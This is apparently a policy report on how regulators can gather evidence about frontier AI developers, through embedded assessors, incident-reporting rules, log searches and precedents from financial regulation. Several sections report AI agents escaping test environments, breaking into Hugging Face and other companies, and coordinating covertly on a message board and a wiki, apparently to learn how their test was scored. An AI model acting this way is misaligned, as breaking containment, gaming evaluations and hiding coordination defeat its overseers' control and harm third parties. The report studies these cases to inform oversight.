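Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, a restriction that would seriously hamper a bank examiner. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for redactions just because a finding is unflattering.

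### What a regulator can learn from the assessors

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

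Officials deciding how quickly they need a rule would want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic, but they cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

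Anthropic had far more power over the text of an earlier review. It could veto publication and redact anything, but it redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Those reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. Assessors with deeper access see more of what the company wants to keep secret, so a right to publish gives them less freedom than it appears to.

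The subject of an assessment probably matters as well, because the pace of a company's research is a more valuable secret than how well it monitors its agents. Early in 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because the pilot covered four companies, it could also show officials how practices differ, which an assessor at a single developer cannot do.

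Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against relying on assessors' private conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "audit" the risk, because methods are unsettled and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. If only a few insiders see the evidence, other researchers cannot find the insiders' mistakes or agree on standards. This seems especially important for officials writing a rule, who need reasons they can defend in public.

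Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and assessors try to verify or disprove them. One claim in Apollo's pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Officials who know the claim, the test and the result can judge whether a rule could require the same test of all developers, even if the underlying records stay secret.

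Under its published terms, Transluce reports its full findings to OpenAI's board committee, and the terms do not mention any regulator. The public report leaves out results on internal-only models, so officials considering a rule on internal deployment would not see the findings they most need. METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on methods, which gives the Office expertise but not access to a company's confidential information.

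A regulator with its own legal powers can still use a redacted report. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and officials could turn the items it could not discuss into a list of questions instead of guessing what to ask. In the EU, the Commission might send those questions to Anthropic under Article 91 of the AI Act, although the Act's research exemption could be an obstacle. The Commission would have to protect the answers.

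Officials could also copy METR's method. Its work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, roughly a third of what the 2009 stress test took for each bank. A similar assessment of all twelve hypothetical developers would take 336 person-weeks, or a little over eight weeks for the AI Office's 40 AI safety staff. That is a lot of work for a small office, but far less than keeping a team of 16 at each developer all year.

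## Incident reports and data from products in use

A regulator that lacks the resources to place examiners in every firm can still require every firm to report when something goes wrong. Officials spend little time on such a system until they have a report to handle, and reports can cover failures that appear only after a product has passed its tests. But someone has to notice the problem, recognise that the rules cover it, and send the report.

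### Designing a reporting rule

Officials first have to define an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

One reason to include near misses in incident reports is that they usually outnumber accidents. Suppose an industry has four serious accidents one year and two the next. If the underlying rate had stayed at four a year, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 24% of the time, so the fall is weak evidence that safety improved. A fall in reported near misses from 200 to 100 is very unlikely to be chance, though it might only mean that firms were reporting fewer of them. Officials could reduce the amount they have to read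 by asking for a monthly count and full details of only the worst few.

With a short reporting deadline, officials hear of an incident while they can still act, but the firm may not yet know much about it. In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A rule could require firms to send a brief notice to a named government contact within days and a full account later.

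One agency can receive reports while another imposes fines. In American aviation, reports go to NASA, which removes the reporter's identity, according to a summary by TinyFish. The aviation regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. Anonymity would be harder to provide in an industry as small as frontier AI.

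*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share incidents and near misses with one another, as well as with governments and independent experts. Details of how they train their models would go only to governments. Developers would receive others' reports only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part. Even so, a developer with a bad safety record might stay out, although it would have the most to learn.

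Publishing incident reports lets outsiders correct them and gives officials evidence they can cite in a rule. It can also help attackers and make firms more guarded in what they report. Officials could publish each report after the firm has fixed the flaw and leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

Officials must decide whether to make reporting compulsory. The FCC tried voluntary reporting of outages on newer communications networks around 2000 and made it mandatory in 2004. Even mandatory reporting is of little use for problems that firms have not noticed.

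### Problems that nobody notices

Medicine shows why some harms are never reported. If a patient's skin turns yellow a week after starting a new drug, the doctor may well suspect the drug and write to the regulator. If the patient has a heart attack instead, the doctor is much less likely to write, because heart attacks are common even without the drug.

Suppose that 400 of every 100,000 patients on an older painkiller have a heart attack each year, compared with 600 of every 100,000 similar patients on a new one. If a million people take the new drug, it causes about 2,000 extra heart attacks a year. But a doctor with 50 patients on it would expect 0.3 heart attacks a year instead of 0.2, a difference too small to notice in one practice. Officials could find it by comparing the health records of the two groups, even if nobody had suspected the drug. They would have to check that doctors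 had not been giving the new drug to sicker patients.

Counts of reports can mislead even when doctors do send them in. Thirty reports about a drug with 3 million users is a rate of 10 per million, while ten reports about a drug with 200,000 users is a rate of 50 per million. News coverage of a drug may also prompt more reports even if the harm hasn't changed.

### Estimating what goes unreported

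Officials can estimate how many incidents they are missing if they have two lists from independent sources. With invented numbers, suppose that in one year AI companies report 40 break-ins by their agents, outsiders such as victims and researchers find 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The companies therefore reported 10 of the 25 that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all break-ins, the total is about

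40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists contain 55 different break-ins, so about 45 are on neither. With only 10 matches, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 150, even if chance is the only source of error.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. In practice, conspicuous incidents are more likely to be on both. Suppose that there were really 200 break-ins, 50 of them conspicuous and 150 quiet:

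| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All break-ins | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Companies report | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Outsiders find | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| On both lists, on average | 9 | About 1 | About 10 |

The totals match the first example, so officials would again estimate 100, which is half the true number.

The lists also overlap too much if companies report some incidents only after outsiders have exposed them. If this late reporting explains 5 of the 10 matches, officials should remove those 5 from the companies' list. The estimate then becomes 35 × 25 / 5 = 175. Officials can make this correction only if they record when each report arrived and when the incident became public.

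Missed matches have the opposite effect. If officials fail to see that two reports describe the same event, they count too few matches and their estimate is too high. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and an AI system writes the summaries. In July 2026 the monitor carried one entry on OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*) and a later one that added four other platforms (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*). Officials would have to decide whether to count these breaches as one incident or five before comparing the monitor with any other list.

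### Reporting laws for AI

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report break-ins by their agents, according to Fischer and Presta, so American reporting duties come mainly from the states. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets more specific deadlines, which The Next Web gives in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

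| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

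The definitions have mattered more than the deadlines. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met it. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

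According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, a threshold that leaves out the Hugging Face case is too high. After the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to choose thresholds that fit a policy's purpose and are easy to revise.

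The EU's definition is broader but disputed. It covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission's non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the case probably falls outside the reporting duty because of the AI Act's exemption for testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Commission says that the duties of companies with the most advanced models begin when they start training a model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

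Because the law is unclear, companies largely decide for themselves what to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends that reporting rules expressly cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. That seems the most useful change for officials studying internal deployment, since they would no longer need to prove that someone had been harmed.

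### Who knew about the break-ins, and when

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are the best test so far of what officials learn from incident reports.

| Incident | How authorities learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told the Commission | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
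| Anthropic models break into three companies | Anthropic told the Commission before its announcement | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry, May | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | Outside researchers published their findings in September |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki, spring | OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, on a date the Commission would not give | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |

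Hugging Face knew about the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already detected and contained the attack when it disclosed the incident. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after that disclosure.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the break-in. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August. But Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials were in a better position to know, and GovAI also says OpenAI notified the EU authorities.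 The Commission therefore almost certainly heard from OpenAI directly, though Benifei may have been right about how members of parliament found out.

The officials gave no dates, so OpenAI's notice could have reached them days or only hours before its announcement. They may have learned of the attack itself from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. Officials need precise dates to judge whether a company met a deadline. A report form could have fields for when the company's systems first raised an alarm, when an employee first read it, and when the company concluded its own model was responsible.

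A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems case to the AI Office (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The researchers who made the case public said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks. If OpenAI is right, the case may not have been reportable, but under the present rules the company is the first to decide whether a case must be reported.

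Sources also conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki, where its agents had passed messages to one another for two months in about 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not, while The Next Web cites a Commission spokesperson confirming that a report had arrived. The spokesperson's statement is the stronger evidence. Euractiv may have been describing the situation before OpenAI filed, in which case the report probably followed the publicity. That kind of link between publicity and reporting would make a two-list estimate too low.

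Companies also delayed telling the public. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

### What METR's investigation added

Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) described in late July how greatly early accounts of the Hugging Face break-in differed in the amount of detail they gave. Hugging Face had first attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent". Küsters recounts that by early August, technical details presented at the Black Hat security conference showed many copies of AI models sharing ways to break in.

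OpenAI let METR investigate, and the results were published on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test they were taking, not stealing the answers.

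These findings would change what an official puts in a rule. If one agent had escaped, the obvious remedy would be a stronger barrier around each agent. An official who knows that hundreds cooperated would also want companies to watch for communication between agents, and might ask whether the way companies score tests encourages break-ins. Officials relying on the first short notice would probably have missed both points.

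METR needed OpenAI's consent, however, and GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations of these incidents were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. The EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI wants one after every sufficiently serious incident or near miss, which seems right, since a company has an interest in how its own accident is described. Officials would have to set the threshold high enough for the few qualified investigators to keep up.

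### Searching companies' logs

Officials could look for AI incidents much as they can search health records for side effects. Developers keep logs of what their agents do. A regulator could write one search, ask every developer to run it on its logs, and collect only the totals. For example, the search might count how many times in June an agent under test contacted a computer outside the test network without permission. Comparable totals from all the developers would show how common the problem is, and the logs would never leave the companies.

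The search would work only if developers kept the same records for long enough. GovAI recommends specifying which data they must preserve. It also calls for more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, which would have helped Hugging Face.

A developer still has to find the serious events among many harmless ones. Küsters distinguishes spotting misbehaviour in one agent's record from raising useful alarms across millions of records. Suppose a developer's software checks 5 million agent runs a month and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. Staff would get about 5,000 false alarms a month and might easily overlook ten real break-ins among them. Officials should therefore ask how many incidents staff found and how many alarms they had time to read.

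### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials about incidents that their company noticed but did not report. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki incident weeks before the company said anything publicly, so an employee could have told a regulator in that time. Employees are much less help with incidents that nobody at the company noticed. For those, officials have to rely on victims, outside researchers and logs.

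The AI Office has channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a model. The EU also has a complaint tool open to anyone, including people whose websites an agent has taken over. Victims may not know which company's agent was responsible, so the tool should accept complaints against an unknown developer.

Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). As a result, the state could miss a lot of information. If a law protects only staff who manage safety risks, for instance, an engineer who discovers a break-in while fixing something else would risk losing their job by reporting it.

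Tips are a poor second list for estimating the total number of incidents, because employees mostly know about the ones their company knows about. Suppose employees tell officials about 8 break-ins, 6 of which are among the 40 that companies reported. The estimated total is then 40 × 8 / 6, or about 53, which is less than the 55 already known from the companies' reports and the outsiders' findings. Tips are still useful as leads. If an employee says that agents got out of a test in March, officials can ask the company for that month's logs.

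## Moving from findings to a rule

Once officials have collected answers, comparisons, test results and incident reports, they must decide whether they know enough to write a rule and how binding to make it. In the United States, they also need evidence they may legally make public. Since 2021, financial regulators in Singapore, Canada and the United States have tried to turn what they learned about AI into rules, and the American attempt failed.

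### Three attempts in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, started with a thematic review of selected banks in mid-2024 to find good practices that others could copy. It published them that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS did not name the banks, and mostly used phrases such as "most banks" and "some banks" instead of counts. That is enough detail for a bank looking for ideas, but officials deciding whether to make every firm keep a list of its AI models would want to know whether "most" meant six banks in ten or nine.

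MAS opened a consultation on draft guidelines on 13 November 2025. According to its announcement, carried by Mondo Visione, the draft built on the 2024 review and on discussions with firms. In March 2026, while still reviewing the comments, MAS released a toolkit written with 24 industry partners, according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026.

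Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published a draft guideline before it surveyed firms about AI. Draft Guideline E-23, released on 20 November 2023, covers how firms should manage the risks of the models they use, including AI. A month later, OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) sent firms a voluntary questionnaire about AI and quantum computing, with both fixed-choice and open questions (Contant, 2024).

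The questionnaire therefore cannot have prompted the draft. OSFI could draft first because it was extending a 2017 guideline on models at deposit-taking institutions to other firms. The answers could still have influenced the final version. The extended deadline for replies was 4 March 2024, according to Law360 Canada's *OSFI's expanding role in regulation of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, and comments on the draft closed later that month. But the letter accompanying the final text, OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, attributes the changes to comments on the draft and does not mention the questionnaire. The two agencies published their findings in September 2024. Blakes' *OSFI and FCAC report on AI use and risk* notes that the share of institutions using AI had risen from 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023.

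Klass (2024), in *AI, Behavioral Prompts, and Other Emerging Technology*, recounts that in August 2021 the SEC asked the public for information on how brokers and investment advisers used prompts, games and similar features to engage investors online, partly to decide whether it needed new rules. In July 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, and its examiners sent out their AI sweep letters the same year. The SEC later withdrew the proposal.

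| | Singapore | Canada | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | Review of banks, mid-2024 | Questionnaire, 20 December 2023 | Public request for information, 27 August 2021 |
| Findings published | 5 December 2024 | September 2024 | None from the AI sweep |
| Draft or proposal | 13 November 2025 | 20 November 2023 | 26 July 2023 |
| Final version | 7 October 2026 | 11 September 2025 | None (withdrawn) |
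| Takes effect | 7 October 2027, the rest a year later | 1 May 2027 | Never |
| Months from first question to final version | About 27 | About 21 | 23 months to the proposal, then no rule |
| Months from first question to first effect | About 39 | About 40 | Never |

Canada's OSFI and Singapore's MAS could be said to have started earlier, because OSFI had discussed AI with the industry before it wrote its draft and MAS had published principles for the use of AI in 2018. Their documents are guidelines, which set out what supervisors expect, while the SEC wanted a binding rule.

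Even so, 40 months is a long time for this technology. In the 2024 review, MAS found that banks were mostly using generative AI to help staff, not to deal directly with customers. By the time it issued the guidelines, it was planning to consult again in 2027, on AI agents. In October 2026, seven months before E-23 was due to take effect, OSFI warned that frontier AI could amplify cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

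About half of Canada's 40 months is time for firms to prepare. OSFI proposed 12 months, firms asked for three years, and OSFI settled on a little under 20 months.

### Broad definitions and strict duties

The SEC's proposal covered any model, algorithm or "correlation matrix" that predicts or guides investment-related behaviour, a definition that could include much ordinary software. Canadian firms complained that OSFI's definition of a model was also too broad, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad. The broad definition did less harm in Canada because what a firm has to do depends on how risky the model is, and models that carry no risk can stay off the firm's list.

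The SEC would have required firms to "eliminate or neutralize" the effect of any conflict that put their own interests ahead of investors'. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough. Klass describes strong industry opposition. Members of the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee also drafted a recommendation to narrow the rule to the risks specific to AI and predictive analytics that interact directly with investors.

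Better evidence might not have saved the proposal, because the SEC's leadership had changed by the time it was withdrawn. But the SEC could easily have found the problem with the definition by asking ten advisers to list every tool they thought the draft covered. If one had listed 400 tools, including the spreadsheet that calculates its fees, the drafters would have known to change the wording before publishing the proposal.

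### When officials know enough

Officials can stop collecting evidence when no likely result would change their choice, or when waiting would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. Suppose a rule costs C a year and prevents harm worth H a year if the practice it targets is dangerous. If officials think there is a probability p that it is dangerous, the rule is worth having when

p × H > C.

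The invented rule would make all twelve developers finish cyberattack tests before staff use a model. Suppose it would cost $30 million a year and, if early use is dangerous, prevent $100 million of harm a year. The officials should adopt it if they think the chance of danger is above 30%, and they currently estimate it at 60%.

Someone proposes a year-long study that would give a reassuring result 80% of the time if early use is harmless and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. A reassuring result would lower the officials' estimate of the probability that early use is dangerous from 60% to 36% (0.18/0.50). That is still above their 30% threshold for adopting the rule, so they would adopt it whatever the study found and should not wait for the results.

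A better study might give a reassuring result 90% of the time if early use is harmless and only 10% of the time if it is dangerous. A reassuring result would then lower the estimate to 14%, and officials would drop the rule. This study could change their choice, but they still have to ask whether it is worth a year's delay:

- If they adopt the rule now, the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 30 = $30 million a year.
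- If they wait, and adopt it only after a worrying result, the expected gain is 0.54 × 100 − 0.58 × 30 = $36.6 million a year, starting a year later.

Waiting for the study improves the decision by $6.6 million a year but forgoes the $30 million that the rule would have gained in the first year. Waiting pays off only if the decision then stands for at least five years, and few AI rules are likely to last that long unchanged.

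The officials could also adopt the rule now, run the study at the same time, and repeal the rule if the result is reassuring. This is usually the best choice if repeal is easy and most of the cost comes year by year. If developers have to build expensive laboratories in the first month, they will not get that money back after a repeal, so the case for waiting is stronger.

Officials seldom know H to within a factor of ten. They can still ask which result would change their minds, and stop gathering evidence if nobody on the team can name one. Officials who have already made up their minds could abuse this test to avoid awkward evidence, so it would help to ask someone who opposes the rule the same question.

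Examiners sometimes stop visiting firms when they no longer learn anything new, but a few visits can easily miss an uncommon practice.

Officials can also make rules in stages, so they don't need to know enough about everything at once. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore closes consultation on guidelines on artificial intelligence*, Singapore's requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply a year later. MAS left extra guidance on AI agents for the 2027 consultation, which seems sensible, since it reviewed banks before agents were common.

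### Confidential findings and the public record

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version. Courts have added that the public must be able to see the technical data behind a rule. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), a case about a rule on internet access over power lines, a federal appeals court faulted the FCC for relying on staff studies that it had released with passages blacked out. The court told the agency to disclose the studies in full and take comments on them.

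Examination findings are normally confidential, which is partly why firms are candid with examiners. Suppose examiners learn that seven of twelve banks do not retest an AI model after its supplier updates it. That would be good evidence for a rule, but the agency cannot publish the files. If it leaves the finding out, a court may decide that the rule lacks support. If it states the finding without the files, banks can object that they cannot check it.

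Agencies can get round this in several ways, all of which lose some information.

An agency can publish an anonymised report before it proposes a rule, as the SEC did after its 2014 cybersecurity sweep, so that anyone can dispute the findings. Anonymising works well with 106 firms, but in a report on twelve AI developers, a phrase such as "a developer that lets anyone download its models" might be enough to identify one of them.

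Aggregated data reveals less about each firm, but it can leave out what commenters most need. In the earlier example, the developers' staff used new models for between 0 and 90 days before the cyberattack tests finished. Officials could publish that nine of the twelve developers finished the tests within ten days of staff first using the model, which would support a ten-day limit. The other three took 12, 45 and 90 days. Commenters could not tell whether those three were careless or ran better tests, so officials would need public evidence of the reason from another source.

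The third way is to ask again in public. Officials use the confidential findings only to decide what to ask, then invite comments. The firms with the worst practices may not reply, though, and the process can be slow. The SEC took 23 months to go from its request to its proposal.

An agency could also let commenters' outside lawyers and experts read the files under a promise of secrecy, as the European Commission does in cases that could end in a fine. That would allow the fullest check on the evidence, but it would probably also make firms more guarded with examiners, since their rivals' lawyers might read the results.

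Guidance avoids most of this trouble, because an agency can usually issue it without inviting comments. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework lists sixteen components, including human control, testing and suppliers (OCC, 2026). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, observes that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules and argues that examiners already have tools to keep these systems safe. That may be true of banks, which have had examiners for a long time, but AI developers have no equivalent. Banks may also treat the framework's list as if it were a rule.

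### How much each kind of rule demands

A first rule doesn't have to be a permanent one, and weaker forms need less evidence.

| Form | What officials need to know first | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Some examples of practice that works | Firms ignore it, or examiners treat it as binding |
| Duty to report | Which firms and which events matter | The definition misses the important events |
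| Rule with an expiry date | A remedy that some firms already use, and its rough cost | Firms do the minimum and wait for it to lapse |
| Permanent rule on conduct | The costs and effects at every kind of firm | It becomes outdated and is hard to change |

Principles-based guidance requires the least knowledge from supervisors because it leaves the hard questions to firms. E-23 bans no type of model, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*. When firms asked what to do about suppliers that refuse to share enough documentation, OSFI answered that each firm was responsible for getting it. OSFI also refused to give firms a grace period for checking suppliers' updates after the updates go live, though firms may make limited exceptions of their own.

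This is a reasonable answer from an agency that supervises banks but not their software suppliers. It still leaves a gap in understanding, because a small insurer has little power over a large AI company, and OSFI will not learn how the supplier's model works by telling the insurer to find out. Some Canadian banks and insurers will probably find that they can't prove how their AI makes decisions by the deadline, which *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) described in July as less than a year away.

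A rule with an expiry date suits officials who adopt a remedy while still studying it. The rule should require firms to keep the records officials will need to decide whether to renew it. If a replacement takes 27 months, as Singapore's guidelines did, work on replacing a three-year rule has to begin nine months after the rule takes effect, when there is little evidence of how well it works. A five-year rule would give officials almost three years of results first. If nobody does this work, the rule either lapses by accident or gets extended without a review.

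### Should a reporting duty come first?

Officials need to know less to write a reporting duty than to write a rule on conduct. They have to describe the events they want reported, but they do not have to know the cause of a problem or its remedy. The reports are useful whatever officials decide later, even if they decide to do nothing. In the United States, a reporting law can also specify from the start which parts of the reports the agency may publish, so that officials build up evidence they can cite in a rule.

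The argument for a reporting rule is strongest when officials know little, and it depends on a good definition of what must be reported. The threshold in California's reporting law, for example, was too high to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Reports also describe failures rather than ordinary practice, so officials would still need surveys or examinations to find out what careful firms do and what it costs them.

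The main objection to a reporting duty is that it can replace a rule on conduct. Legislators can point to it as proof of action, and companies that would fight a costly rule may accept a cheap reporting form. Meanwhile, companies build more products around their current practices, which makes a later rule more expensive. The record so far is mixed. New York and Illinois copied California's narrow definition of an incident, but OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after the Hugging Face case, so a weak reporting law doesn't always end the debate.

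Legislators could reduce the risk by writing the next step into the law. For example, two years after the first reports, the agency would have to propose a rule on conduct or publish its reasons for not doing so. A date is a better trigger than a number of reported incidents, because a number would give companies a strong reason to underreport.

Officials should act without waiting for reports if a remedy is already known and costs little compared with the harm. Several companies' agents have broken into real systems during tests, and another two years of incident reports would be unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether developers should check that a test network is cut off from the internet. Officials could require that check now and use a reporting duty to learn about problems they do not yet know how to fix.

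## Finding out about frontier AI deployments, step by step

Before writing a rule on internal deployment, officials would need to know which developers use stronger models internally than the ones they sell, what they use them for, and under what safeguards. They could not learn this by watching the market. When a developer sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals, so officials learn only what the developer chooses to tell them.

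Developers also give internal models some of their most sensitive work. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. A fault in such a model could carry over into the next public model.

### What counts as stronger

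A developer may have a better model that it has not released. Its staff may also use a released model without the safeguards that restrict customers, or run it with far more computing power and access to the company's own code. A developer whose staff only use released models in these ways could truthfully answer "none" to a question about unreleased models.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it too. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively inside the company. The broader definition seems better for finding out about deployments, although nearly every developer would then have something to report and officials would have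 to sort the important cases from the rest.

Officials also need a way to measure how capable a model is. Charnock and colleagues suggest using scores on public tests of AI research and programming, but they note that the best models may be nearing the maximum scores. A model that scores 98% looks barely better than one that scores 96%, though it makes half as many mistakes. Harder tasks would make such differences easier to see. Officials should also give each model the same computing budget, because models generally do better with more computing power.

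### Facts that officials cannot demand

Regulators normally establish that the law covers an activity, demand information about it, and then check whether the firm complies. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for internal models. Whether the law applies can depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how staff use it. Officials often cannot demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies.

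Their clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying the model, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that kept its model to itself could therefore refuse the request without being affected by the ban.

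The problem is smaller for well-known companies. Officials know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, so they know whom to ask, even if they don't know which models to ask about. It is worst when a company never releases its model. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model above New York's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and uses it only for its own research. Under the state's RAISE Act, only developers with revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, have to register and report on internal use. Smaller developers must publish a report when they release a model, but this start-up never releases one, so it would have to tell the state only about a critical safety incident.

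Regulators can avoid this difficulty by using general powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can send a study order to a company whether or not it meets the definitions in an AI law, so the agency could ask a handful of likely companies whether they have trained such a model.

The EU has a partial solution. Providers must notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). It is less clear which duties apply if the model then stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers such models, because the Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". On their reading, the exemption for research and testing ends once staff start relying on the model, and a separate exemption covers only systems built solely for scientific research.

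That argument looks stronger for a model that staff use every day than for one that breaks out during a test. No court has ruled on it, and it concerns use in the EU, so it might not apply to a developer whose staff use a model only in California. Even if the Act applies, a provider must submit detailed reports on a model's risks only when it places the model on the market. For models that stay internal, officials mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

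### Powers in December 2026

The table includes duties that begin in January 2027.

| Place | What officials can get | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice of the largest models in training; incident reports; answers and documents on demand; their own evaluations of models | Reach over models that stay inside a company is untested |
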